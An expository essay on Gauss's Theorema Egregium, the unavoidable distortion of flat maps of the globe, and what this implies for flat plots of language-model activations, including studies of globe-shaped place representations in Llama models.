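# Gauss's Theorema Egregium and the Distortion of Flat Plots of Model Activations

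## Activation vectors, distance and the plots made from them

In 1827, Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that the Gaussian curvature of a surface, a number, can be calculated from lengths measured within the surface. This result is called the *Theorema Egregium* (Latin for "remarkable theorem"). A sphere and a plane have different Gaussian curvatures, so no flat map of a sphere, or of any region of one, can show every distance at the same scale.

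Neural network researchers often compare their plots to maps of the globe. A network stores what it has computed about an input as a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers plot these lists as points on a flat page to see which are close together. The plots distort distances, as maps do. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, liken choosing a plotting method to choosing a map projection. The comparison is fair within limits, but a flat plot of points in thousands of dimensions can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to Gauss's theorem.

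### How a network produces the points

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the standard design, a lookup table first gives each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every token that could come next.

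An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or token. Just as two numbers fix a point on a page, a vector of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The space that contains a layer's activation vectors is called its representation space.

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded vectors at six places in every block of LLaMA-7B, an older model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per vector. Running 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through the model produced about 25 million vectors. Newer models have longer vectors. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, lists 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. According to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its designers also changed the plain running total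 so that later layers draw on earlier ones with weights that depend on how much each contributes. Every layer still produces a vector for each token.

An activation vector has to carry the information about a token that later layers will use, such as its meaning, its grammar and the topic of the passage, and a longer vector can carry more. The linear representation hypothesis, which Ning and colleagues summarise, is that each such property has its own direction in the space, and a vector is a sum of steps along these directions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent many more properties than this by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them.

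### What researchers look for in the plots

These plots are most often used to look for clusters. Ning and colleagues plotted the outputs of attention components and MLPs from the middle blocks, and the two kinds of output occupied separate regions. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) uses plots to look for a similar split between faithful and unfaithful reasoning.

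The activation vectors for some concepts form loops or curves. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows that in Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the seven weekdays lie in calendar order around a closed loop.

Other plots show how a model's activations change over time. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed models a chain of reasoning one step at a time, recorded a vector after each step, and drew the sequence as a path. The positions of the points mostly reflected the topic, while the direction of each step reflected the logical form of the argument, even across topics and languages. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, and found that the model drifted away from its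 usual assistant character.

Outliers can also make a plot hard to read. In LLaMA-7B, the first token of a passage nearly always gets an extremely long vector in the middle layers. A few such vectors can stretch the axes so much that the other points are squeezed together, so Ning and colleagues often left them out or rescaled all vectors to the same length. De Bodt and colleagues note that in other fields, people have found duplicate samples and wrong labels from odd points and suspicious clusters.

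### Two kinds of distance, and other relations

The representation space may have thousands of dimensions while the points for one concept occupy very little of it. A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks like flat space up close. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, use ethanol as an example. Its molecule has nine atoms, each with three coordinates, so one arrangement of the atoms is a point in 27 dimensions. Most of the variation comes from the rotation of two groups of atoms, so two angles nearly fix the arrangement, and the possible arrangements form a surface shaped like the skin of a doughnut. The surface's intrinsic dimension is 2. A straight line between two possible arrangements passes mostly through physically impossible ones. Chemists care about the intrinsic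 distance, which is the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface, rather than the Euclidean distance, which is measured along the straight line through the surrounding space.

Suppose the seven weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle. Thursday would be three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is when measured around the circle, but only about 2.25 times as far when measured in a straight line.

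To test which distance a model uses, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve through the average activation vector for each day and another through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The correlations were lower for straight-line distances between the activations, at 0.89 and 0.53. Some of the agreement between the curves is expected, because both run through the same days in the same order, so distances along them tend to rise together. Their interventions are better evidence. Moving the activation along the curve took the model's answer through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, whereas moving it along the straight line made probability jump between days that are not adjacent.

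There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises a result by Modell and colleagues, who assume that a model represents a concept continuously and gives different values different vectors. They also assume that, for nearby values of the concept, cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) falls as the distance between the values grows. Under these assumptions, path lengths along the manifold recover the distances between the concept's values.

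Distance is only part of what a reader might want from a plot.

| Relation | A plot keeps it if | A question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | every pair of points is as far apart on the page as in the space, up to one common scale | How large a change turns one vector into another? |
| Intrinsic distance | distances on the page match shortest paths along the manifold | How many days separate Monday and Thursday? |
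| Angle | curves cross at the same angle on the page as in the space | Do two concepts have perpendicular directions? |
| Area or density | regions of equal size take up equal room | Where do the inputs crowd together? |
| Nearest neighbours | the points closest to a given point stay closest | Which inputs does the model treat as alike? |
| Order along a curve | points follow one another in the same sequence | Do the years run from early to late? |
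| Straightness | points on a straight line stay on one | Does a property grow along a single direction? |
| Connectedness | one piece stays one piece, separate pieces stay separate, and a loop stays closed | Are there two groups or one? |

A plot that kept every straight-line distance would also keep neighbourhoods, angles, areas and distances measured within the surface the points lie on. But a plot can keep every neighbourhood and still lose the distances, as *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* points out. It can also keep distances within a surface while changing straight-line distances. For example, unrolling a rolled-up sheet of paper keeps every length, angle and area within the sheet, but points that faced each other across a narrow gap end up far apart. A map that keeps all distances is called an isometry, and for a curved manifold one has to specify whether these are straight-line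 distances or distances within the manifold.

### Distortion, worked on three points

In *Finite Metric Spaces*, a survey of the mathematics of distances among finitely many points, Linial uses a single number, the distortion, to measure how badly a map fails to preserve distances. The distortion is the largest factor by which the map stretches any distance, multiplied by the largest factor by which it shrinks any distance. A distortion of 1 means that the map changes distances only by a uniform scale.

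Three points, each at distance 1 from the other two, can be drawn on a page as an equilateral triangle with distortion 1. If they are placed on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, two of the distances are still 1, but the outer pair is 2 apart. The largest stretch is 2 and the largest shrinkage is 1, so the distortion, which is their product, is 2. Positions 0, 10 and 20 also give a distortion of 2. The largest stretch is then 20, and the shrinkage factor is 1/10 because every distance grows at least tenfold.

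No other placement on a line does better. If the two gaps are *p* and *q*, with *p* no larger than *q*, the largest stretch is *p* + *q* and the largest shrinkage is 1/*p*. Their product, (*p* + *q*)/*p*, is at least 2.

The example has to use a line because any three points fit exactly in a plane. Among *n* points there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances, and *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* notes that one can enforce only 2*n* − 3 of them in a plane. Both counts are 3 for three points, but for a thousand points they are 499,500 and 1,997. Points that already lie in a plane keep all their distances, but activation vectors rarely lie in one.

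Distortion measures only the worst case, so one badly placed pair can give a plot a high distortion even if the other pairs are placed well. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Dimensionality Reduction for Practical Measures* (Bartal, Fandina and Larsen, 2021) therefore also studies measures that pool the errors of all pairs. One is stress, usually defined as the square root of the ratio of the summed squared errors in distance to the summed squared original distances. For the three points at 0, 1 and 2, the stress is about 0.58. Moving them to 0, 2/3 and 4/3 lowers it to 0.33, the lowest possible on a line. The distortion is 2 in both cases, so a plot can improve in stress without improving in distortion.

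### Four ways to draw the points

A projection, in the broad sense, is any rule that assigns each high-dimensional point a position in two or three dimensions. Most plots of activations use one of four methods.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear projection. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and plots each point's position along the first two or three. It discards the other directions, which together may account for most of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers from a language model, and the first two components accounted for 6.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues, who plotted vectors for hundreds of characters that a model can play, needed between 4 and 19 components to account for 70% of the variance, depending on the model.

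Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places the points so that distances on the page match the original distances as closely as possible across all pairs. Classical MDS gives the same picture as PCA when its input is straight-line distances. Isomap applies classical MDS to estimated intrinsic distances instead, and can unroll a curved sheet.

t-SNE, from 2008, places points so that near neighbours stay near, with little regard for how far apart the rest were. It is good at pulling clusters out of a cloud. The gaps between those clusters have no fixed meaning.

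UMAP, introduced in 2018, also starts from each point's nearest neighbours. De Bodt and colleagues attribute its main difference from t-SNE to a stronger attraction between neighbours, which makes the clusters tighter. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) applies UMAP to activations only as a step before clustering, "not as visual evidence of global geometry".

Linear and nonlinear methods also respond differently when data change. A fixed linear projection places each point according to that point alone, while t-SNE and UMAP place it according to the whole dataset. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) illustrates this with a small network trained on handwritten digits, which suddenly learned to recognise the digit 1 in the 14th round of training and the digit 7 in the 21st. Both jumps are easy to see in a linear projection but hard to find in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, because all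 the points move from one round to the next.

None of these methods involves a sphere, but *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that the language model Mistral Large 2 arranges stars and constellations on one. According to the same paper, the shapes previously known in language models were either flat, as with US states, or one-dimensional, as with months. Does Gauss's theorem apply to plots of all these shapes, or only to some? If a plot cannot keep every relation in the table, which one should it keep?

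## The globe on a flat page: what Gauss's theorem forbids

Four points are enough to prove that no flat map of a globe can preserve all distances. They are the north pole and three points spaced 120° apart on the equator of a sphere of radius 1, with distances measured along the surface. The pole is a quarter of a circle from each equator point, a distance of π/2, or about 1.57. The equator points are a third of a circle from one another, a distance of 2π/3, or about 2.09.

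On a page, three points equally far apart form an equilateral triangle, and the only point equally far from all three corners is the centre. Each side is √3 times the distance from the centre to a corner, so if the pole is 1.57 from each corner, the corners must be 2.72 apart instead of the 2.09 on the sphere. Changing the scale does not help, because the ratio of the two distances is 1.33 on the sphere and 1.73 on the page.

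Whitehole's *Proof that the world is not flat* quotes a textbook passage in which the physicist Zee runs the same test on an airline's table of distances. Paris, Berlin and Barcelona can be drawn as a triangle on a flat page, but then there is nowhere to put Rome that gives the correct distance to all three.

No patch of a sphere, however small, can be mapped onto a plane with every distance preserved. On a sphere of radius 1, the points at distance ρ from the pole form a circle. Each point is sin ρ from the sphere's axis, so the circumference is 2π sin ρ. A flat map that preserved every distance would turn this into a circle of radius ρ, whose circumference, 2πρ, is longer. On the Earth, a circle with a radius of 1,000 km is about 26 km shorter than the 6,283 km it would measure on a plane. The relative shortfall is close to ρ²/6 for small circles, so it shrinks quickly with the size of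 the region but never reaches zero. Any point on the sphere can serve as the pole, so every patch contains such circles.

People knew this long before Gauss. Miyachi, Ohshika and Papadopoulos (2025), in *On the Marinus–Ptolemy and Delisle–Euler conical maps*, trace it to the *Spherics* of Menelaus of Alexandria, from the first or second century. Menelaus proved that the angles of a spherical triangle add up to more than 180°. The angles of the triangle between the pole and two of the equator points above are 90°, 90° and 120°, for a total of 300°. He also proved that the line joining the midpoints of two sides is longer than half the third side, whereas in a plane it is half. In the same triangle, these lengths are 1.32 and 1.05. Either fact rules out a flat map that keeps distances.

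Many recent books credit Leonhard Euler with the first proof that no flat map of the globe can keep all distances to scale. Miyachi and colleagues attribute this credit to a poor translation. In 1777 Euler ruled out a "perfect" map, which *Map drawing and foliations of the sphere* (2020) describes as one that keeps lengths along the meridians and parallels and draws the two sets of lines at right angles.

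### Gaussian curvature

Gauss's theorem covers every smooth surface. Gauss (1827), in *General Investigations of Curved Surfaces*, defined curvature by comparing two areas. Each point of a small patch has a normal, the line perpendicular to the surface there. Lines drawn in the same directions from the centre of a sphere of radius 1 mark out a region on the sphere. The curvature is the area of that region divided by the area of the patch, as the patch shrinks to a point. On a flat patch all the normals are parallel, so the region is a single point and the curvature is 0.

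Gauss then proved that the same number can be computed from slices through the surface. A plane that contains the normal at a point cuts the surface in a curve, which near that point resembles an arc of a circle. Turning the plane about the normal changes the circle's radius. The Gaussian curvature at the point is 1 divided by the product of the two extreme radii. It is positive where the two extreme arcs bend the same way, as on a dome, and negative where they bend opposite ways, as on a saddle.

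On a sphere of radius *r*, every slice through a normal is a circle of radius *r*, so the curvature is 1/*r*². On a cylinder, one extreme slice is a circle and the other is a straight line. A straight line has infinite radius, so the cylinder's curvature is 0, however thin it is.

Both the normals and the slices depend on how the surface sits in space, and bending a sheet of paper plainly changes the radii. Gauss proved that bending without stretching never changes their product. A short calculation makes this plausible. Lay the *x* and *y* axes flat against the surface at the point, along the two extreme slices. The height of the surface nearby is then close to ½(*Tx*² + *Vy*²), where *T* and *V* are 1 divided by the extreme radii, so the Gaussian curvature is *TV*. A small step along the surface changes the height by *Tx dx* + *Vy dy*, and Pythagoras's theorem gives its length *ds*:

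*ds*² = (1 + *T*²*x*²) *dx*² + 2*TVxy dx dy* + (1 + *V*²*y*²) *dy*²

The *T*² term involves only *x* and the *V*² term involves only *y*, so spacing the grid lines slightly differently absorbs both. This relabels the points without changing any lengths. Apart from much smaller terms, only the mixed term remains, and it contains *T* and *V* only as the product *TV*. A cap with *T* = *V* = 1 and a more lopsided one with *T* = 2 and *V* = ½ therefore have nearly the same lengths around the point, although they look different from outside.

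The product *TV* can also be calculated from lengths. A small circle of radius ρ on any smooth surface has a circumference close to 2πρ(1 − *TV*ρ²/6), so someone confined to the surface could find its curvature by measuring the circle and its radius. On surfaces of negative curvature, such as the hyperbolic ones used to draw trees, the circumference is greater than 2πρ.

Gauss's own proof is a long elimination. He first expressed the curvature through fifteen quantities that describe the surface's position in space. He then reduced the formula to three quantities, *E*, *F* and *G*, and their first and second rates of change. These three give the length of a small step in any coordinates *p* and *q*:

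*ds*² = *E dp*² + 2*F dp dq* + *G dq*²

The Theorema Egregium follows directly. If one surface can be laid on another without stretching, corresponding steps have equal lengths, so *E*, *F* and *G* agree and "the measure of curvature in each point remains unchanged". A sphere has curvature 1/*r*² and a plane has curvature 0, so no piece of a sphere can lie flat without stretching.

A cylinder can be flattened without stretching. Gauss called planes, cylinders and cones "essentially identical" in this respect, and any small enough piece of a surface with zero Gaussian curvature everywhere can be flattened the same way. A whole cylinder must be cut first, which separates neighbouring points, but the cut is needed because the cylinder closes up on itself, not because of its curvature.

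### Keeping angles or keeping areas

If a flat map has to stretch something, the mapmaker can still choose what. Near any one point, a smooth map is almost linear, and a linear map turns a small circle into an ellipse. Let *a* be the largest factor by which the map stretches lengths at that point, in whatever direction this occurs. The direction at right angles to it must also come out at right angles on the page, since otherwise turning slightly towards it would give a still larger stretch. Call the stretch in that second direction *b*. In a direction at angle φ to the first, the stretch is

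√(*a*² cos² φ + *b*² sin² φ)

so *b* is the smallest stretch at the point. A circle of radius 1 on a very small scale becomes an ellipse with half-axes *a* and *b*. Cartographers call it Tissot's indicatrix, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Nicolas Auguste Tissot, and print it at many places on a map to show how the distortion varies. Researchers have begun to draw similar ellipses on plots of data.

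A map is conformal if it preserves the angles between crossing curves. This happens when *a* = *b* everywhere, so that small circles remain circles. A map multiplies small areas by *ab*, so it is equal-area if *ab* = 1 everywhere, once the overall scale is set. A map with both properties would have *a* = *b* = 1 everywhere and would preserve the length of every curve. By Gauss's theorem, no flat map of any region of the globe can do this, so such a map can preserve all angles or all areas, but not both.

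The Mercator map draws every parallel as long as the equator, although the parallel at latitude φ is shorter by the factor cos φ, so it stretches east–west lengths by 1/cos φ. It preserves angles by stretching north–south lengths by the same factor. At 60° north, *a* and *b* are both 2, so areas are four times too large, and at 75° about 15 times. As the mathematics magazine Plus points out, Greenland looks larger than Africa on the map, although Africa is more than 14 times its size.

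The link with curvature is especially direct for conformal maps, because they have a single scale σ at each point. Milnor (1969), in *A Problem in Cartography*, derives the equation it must satisfy when the target is a plane:

Δ log σ = *K*

Here *K* is the Gaussian curvature and Δ is the Laplacian, which measures how far the average of a quantity around a small circle exceeds its value at the centre. If the scale is constant, the left side is 0, so *K* must be 0. On a sphere *K* is positive, so the logarithm of the scale at every point is lower than its average nearby, and the scale cannot be constant even over a small area.

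Lambert's cylindrical map, from the eighteenth century, preserves areas instead of angles. Like Mercator's, it draws every parallel as long as the equator, but it shrinks north–south lengths by a factor of cos φ at latitude φ to compensate. At 60° north, the east–west scale *a* is 2 and the north–south scale *b* is ½, so a small circle on the globe becomes an ellipse four times as wide as it is high. The largest error ω in the angle between two directions satisfies sin(ω/2) = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so ω is about 74° here.

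Many maps are still possible after a mapmaker chooses to preserve angles or areas. Miyachi, Ohshika and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lambert conformal conical projection and the general map*, describe a family of conformal (angle-preserving) maps that Lambert found by drawing the globe on a cone and unrolling it. Narrowing the cone towards a cylinder gives the Mercator map, and opening it towards a flat disc gives the stereographic map, which draws the meridians as straight lines from a pole. They found that, for the eighteenth-century Russian Empire, a map from this family was better in several respects than the one Euler had used. A map can also preserve something other than angles or areas. Projecting half the globe from its centre onto a plane distorts both, but it draws every great circle as a straight line.

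### How large the error has to be

Gauss's theorem says nothing about the size of the error, which matters more to someone reading a map. Milnor found the exact minimum for a spherical cap, the region within some angle α of a central point. He compared the distance between two points on the map with their distance on the sphere, and called the ratio the scale for that pair. Dividing the largest scale in the region by the smallest gives the distortion in Linial's sense. (Milnor takes its logarithm.) For a cap of angular radius α, in radians, no flat map has a distortion below

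α / sin α

The proof is a small extension of the circle argument. On a sphere of radius 1, let σ₁ be the smallest scale and σ₂ the largest. The edge of the cap has length 2π sin α, so its image on the page has length at most 2πσ₂ sin α. Every point on the edge is at distance α from the centre of the cap, so its image is at least σ₁α from the image of the centre. The image of the edge is therefore a closed curve around a disc of radius σ₁α, so it is at least 2πσ₁α long. Together, the two bounds give σ₂/σ₁ ≥ α/sin α.

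For a cap of 10°, which has a radius of about 1,110 km on the Earth, the minimum distortion is 1.0051, so scales need to differ by only half a per cent. For a hemisphere, the minimum is 1.571. The four points at the start of this argument all lie on one hemisphere, but drawing them as an equilateral triangle with the pole in the middle gives a distortion of only 1.30. A few points can therefore be drawn with less distortion than the surface they come from.

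The azimuthal equidistant projection is the only map that reaches the minimum, apart from copies of it that differ in size or position on the page. It draws each point in its true direction and at its true distance from the centre, so all of the stretching is along circles around the centre. Simple formulas for the stretch factors give the added distortion from preserving angles or areas on the same cap.

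| Map of a cap | What it keeps | Distortion, 10° cap | Distortion, hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuthal equidistant | distances and directions from the centre | 1.0051 | 1.571 |
| Stereographic | angles | 1.0077 | 2 |
| Lambert azimuthal equal-area | areas | 1.0077 | 2 |

Of all conformal maps of a cap, the stereographic map has the smallest range of scales. This follows from a theorem of Chebyshev's, which Milnor proves in an appendix: among conformal maps of a region, the one with the smallest range of scales has the same scale all along the boundary. For small caps, the smallest possible error is about one and a half times as large if the map must preserve angles.

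Milnor asked whether, among convex regions of the same area, the round cap is the one that a flat map must distort most. Petrunin (2026) proved that it is in *Milnor's cartography problem*. He cuts the region into thin slices whose inner borders form a tree, lays the tree flat without changing its lengths or angles, and then spreads each slice out from its border. He chooses the slices so that their areas balance the turns in their borders, which keeps the distortion within the limit for the cap.

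The contiguous United States covers about 1.5% of the Earth's surface. A spherical cap of that area has a radius of 14° and a minimum distortion of 1.010. Milnor noted that standard maps of the country had scale errors of at least 2.2%. Petrunin's theorem does not cover the country because its outline is not convex. Petrunin states that a map with an error of about 1% exists, though it might overlap itself when unfolded. He leaves the proof as an exercise.

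The minimum distortion of a flat map grows without limit as the mapped cap approaches the whole sphere. A flat map of the complete globe has infinite distortion because it must either put different places on the same spot or separate neighbouring points. The average error over pairs of points can still be moderate. In *Map Projections Minimizing Distance Errors*, Gott, Mugnolo and Colley take the logarithm of the ratio of map distance to globe distance for each pair, so that doubling a distance counts as much as halving it, and compute the root mean square over random pairs. Lambert's azimuthal equal-area map of the whole sphere, the best known before their work, scores 0.343, a typical error of a factor of about 1.4. They improved on it by moving points around the map according to forces between pairs, much as multidimensional scaling does with data.

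They also point out that judging maps by local stretch alone misses the effect of cuts. A map with many cuts can have low stretch everywhere and still put places that are close together on the globe far apart on the page.

### What the theorem assumes

Gauss's theorem concerns a smooth, two-dimensional surface and the lengths of paths within it. It explains distortion on a page only if the page is flat and has the same number of dimensions as the surface.

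Gauss's theorem also applies to surfaces in spaces with more than three dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a surface has many perpendicular directions at each point, so neither Gauss's definition by normals nor the rule with two extreme radii works as it stands. The formula in terms of *E*, *F* and *G* still works because it uses only lengths within the surface. If activation vectors lie on a smooth surface with non-zero Gaussian curvature, no flat plot can preserve the distances along the surface between all its points.

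A set of activation vectors, however, is finite, and a finite set has no curvature. Milnor mentions that three points on a sphere can be mapped onto a plane without distortion. Any number of points along a short arc of a great circle can also be mapped without distortion, onto a straight line. The theorem is relevant to data when the points cover a surface well enough for their distances to reflect its curvature, as the pole and three equator points do.

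A single curve has no Gaussian curvature either, and one can always straighten an open curve without changing lengths along it.

Gauss's theorem implies that no flat map of a sphere can preserve all intrinsic distances. Such a map can't preserve all straight-line distances either, because it would then also preserve the length of every curve. Unrolling a sheet of paper changes straight-line distances too, but the theorem does not explain this change because the rolled sheet already has zero Gaussian curvature.

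### Surfaces that are not smooth enough

Smoothness matters most when the target has an extra dimension. A sphere in three-dimensional space is rigid if its slice radii are well defined everywhere. *Flexibility of Codimension One $C^{1,\theta}$ Isometric Immersions* (Inauen, 2026) recalls the classical result of Cohn-Vossen and Herglotz for closed, sphere-like surfaces with positive curvature everywhere. Any two twice-differentiable versions of such a surface with the same internal lengths differ only by a rigid motion, possibly with a reflection.

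John Nash and Nicolaas Kuiper showed in 1954 and 1955 that Gauss's restriction no longer holds if the surface needs only a continuously varying tangent plane. Given a shrunken version of the surface, their theorem provides a surface as close to it as one likes on which all lengths are correct. The construction adds ripples, which lengthen paths without moving points far, and then endlessly adds finer ripples on top of those. The slopes converge, but the rates at which they change do not, so slices through the finished surface have no well-defined radii of curvature and Gauss's theorem does not apply.

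The Abel Prize (2021) website describes how a paper cylinder can become a doughnut without stretching, although the outer rim of a doughnut is much longer than the inner one. The HEVEA project in France produced the first images of this in 2012. *An Explicit Isometric Reduction of the Unit Sphere into an Arbitrarily Small Ball* describes a similar transformation for a sphere. In principle, the Earth's surface could shrink to the diameter of a desk globe without changing any distance along it. The published example consists of two ordinary spherical caps joined by an infinitely rippled belt.

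Mathematicians do not yet know exactly how smooth a surface must be to be rigid rather than flexible. They grade smoothness by an exponent θ between 0 and 1. Between two points a small distance *d* apart, the slope may change by at most a constant times *d*^θ, so a larger θ means a smoother surface. Inauen reports that surfaces in three-dimensional space are flexible for θ below 1/3, and that sphere-like surfaces of positive curvature are rigid for θ above 2/3; the range between is unresolved.

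Newell and Nguyen (2026), in *Cartan's and Gauss's equations and rigidity theorems for isometric embeddings*, study Gauss's equation, which relates how a surface bends in space to the curvature determined by lengths measured along it. They proved that the equation still holds for some surfaces too rough to have ordinary second derivatives. The equation can fail on rougher surfaces. Their example is a flat disc bent without stretching into a wavy cone. Lengths along the cone give zero curvature everywhere, but its shape in space has curvature concentrated at the tip.

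None of this gets around the theorem for a flat page. The ripples need a third dimension, and Milnor's bound applies to every flat map of a cap, smooth or not. A three-dimensional plot has room for the ripples, but a rippled sphere would still make a poor plot. Distances along its surface would be correct, but viewers judge distance by the straight line between points, and those lines would be far too short.

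### More than two dimensions

In a manifold with three or more dimensions, each point has a curvature for every two-dimensional plane of directions there, instead of a single Gaussian curvature. Bernhard Riemann worked this out in the 1850s. The shortest paths that leave the point in the directions of one plane sweep out a surface, and the Gaussian curvature of that surface at the point is the sectional curvature for that plane. Different planes can have different values. The Riemann curvature tensor, which encodes all of them, has one independent component at each point of a surface, 6 in three dimensions and 20 in four.

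The counterpart of Gauss's result is that a small piece of an *n*-dimensional manifold can be mapped into flat *n*-dimensional space without changing any lengths if and only if every sectional curvature in the piece is zero.

Ordinary space is flat in any number of dimensions. The representation space of LLaMA-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and with straight-line distances its sectional curvatures are all zero. A circle of radius ρ in it has circumference 2πρ, and the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, as on a page. A solid cube is flat in the same sense, but it has too many dimensions to fit on a page. If activation vectors spread out through many dimensions without following a curved surface, a plot distorts their distances because the page has too few dimensions, not because of Gauss's theorem.

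## Cities and stars: representations in language models shaped like a sphere

Every city has a position on a sphere, and so does every star as seen from the Earth. If a language model arranges its activation vectors for cities or stars in the same way, the vectors lie on a surface with non-zero Gaussian curvature, and by Gauss's theorem any flat plot of them must distort some distances along that surface. The best-known study of places in language models nevertheless produced a flat map.

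Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a linear function of the activation vector, to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they had left out of the fitting. In the largest model the probe reached an R² of 0.91, meaning its predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in the true coordinates. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the R² only to 0.93.

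The predictions form a recognisable map of the world. The map is flat because the probe's two targets were latitude and longitude, so its flatness is little evidence about the shape of the activations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a small network trained to give the compass direction from one US city to another. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98, and plotting the cities along the probe's two directions gave a map of the country. Any two quantities that a linear function can read from the activations will produce a flat plot like this, whatever the other dimensions contain.

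### From an atlas to a globe

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after dropping about 7,000 places whose country the model could not name. One probe predicted latitude and longitude, as before. A second predicted three coordinates, *x*, *y* and *z*, for each place on a globe. The second probe's predictions for held-out places were on average 535 miles from the true locations, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This is about the distance from Paris to Berlin, or 8° along the surface.

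Activations that contain a globe can also yield a good flat map. Suppose they contained a perfect globe and nothing else, with places spread evenly over it. A linear probe for latitude or longitude could then use only *x*, *y* and *z*. The height *z* is the sine of the latitude, which is so nearly proportional to the latitude itself that the latitude probe would reach an R² of 0.99. The longitude probe would reach at most 9/16, or 0.56, because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° at the date line while *x*, *y* and *z* change smoothly there. Longitude is easier to predict for real places, since few of them lie near the date line.

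Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared the shapes directly in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. Their prompts stated which cities three people lived in and asked who lived closest to one of them. For each candidate shape, they calculated how far apart the cities would be on it and fitted a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions to match those distances. They tried a plane, a cylinder, a sphere with distances measured straight through it, and a sphere with distances measured along its surface.

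The sphere with straight-line distances fitted best in all three models, which had two or three billion parameters each, but the margin was small. On held-out cities, its squared errors totaled 10–12% of the summed squared distances, compared with 12–14% for the second-best fit, the sphere with surface distances.

The runner-up could not have fitted perfectly, because no flat space, however many dimensions it has, can reproduce all the surface distances of a sphere as straight-line distances. If four points are spaced a quarter of a turn apart on the equator, opposite points are twice as far apart along the surface as adjacent ones. For straight-line distances to match, the other two points would both have to be exactly halfway between a pair of opposite points. They would then be in the same place, even though they are half a turn apart on the sphere.

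### Could word co-occurrence produce the map?

Readers of jacob_drori's post objected that much simpler models might give a similar result, because the names of nearby places appear in similar text. There was already evidence for this. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, cite a study that predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth using only how often words occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. They also decoded rough world maps from very small language models. The maps improved steadily with model size, although errors remained larger in the southern hemisphere.

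Gurnee and Tegmark had raised a related worry, that a model might have a separate, nearly perpendicular direction for each country and no map. The probe could then learn to assign the right latitude and longitude to each direction, so the geography would come from the probe's training data. To test this, they left each country out of that data in turn. The probe tended to put the missing country in the correct direction but at the wrong distance. They scored each prediction by the share of places that the probe put closer to the true location than the prediction itself. Leaving the country out raised this share from 0.07 to 0.16 in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

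Barenholtz (2026) makes the strongest version of this objection in *World Properties without World Models*. He used static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Predicting a place's coordinates from the average of the vectors for the words in its name gave an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which avoid confusing places that share a name, gave 0.79. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.9 on the same places, with a median error of 760 km compared with 2,450 km.

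Much of this success consists of putting places in the right country. Predicting that every place is at its country's average location gives an R² of 0.96. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every representation he tested did worse than guessing the average location of the missing continent. This is evidence against a complete globe from which the probe simply reads locations, though a probe fitted to the other four continents of a noisy globe might also extrapolate badly.

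Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* how co-occurrence could produce a curved shape. They studied word vectors trained only on how often pairs of words occur together, and assumed that for words naming times or places, this frequency depends only on the distance between those times or places. They proved that each principal component of the vectors is then a wave. For evenly spaced months, the two strongest waves each rise and fall once a year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Places on a map give a curved sheet, and the predicted pattern for the 48 contiguous US states roughly matched a language model's activations.

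They did not work out the case of a whole globe, but the same reasoning applies. The slowest waves on a sphere are the coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*. If these are also the strongest, the top three components form a round globe. Co-occurrence may therefore explain why a model has a globe in its activations. This matters a good deal for whether the model has a real world model, but not for plotting, because a sphere is equally hard to flatten whatever produced it.

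### The night sky

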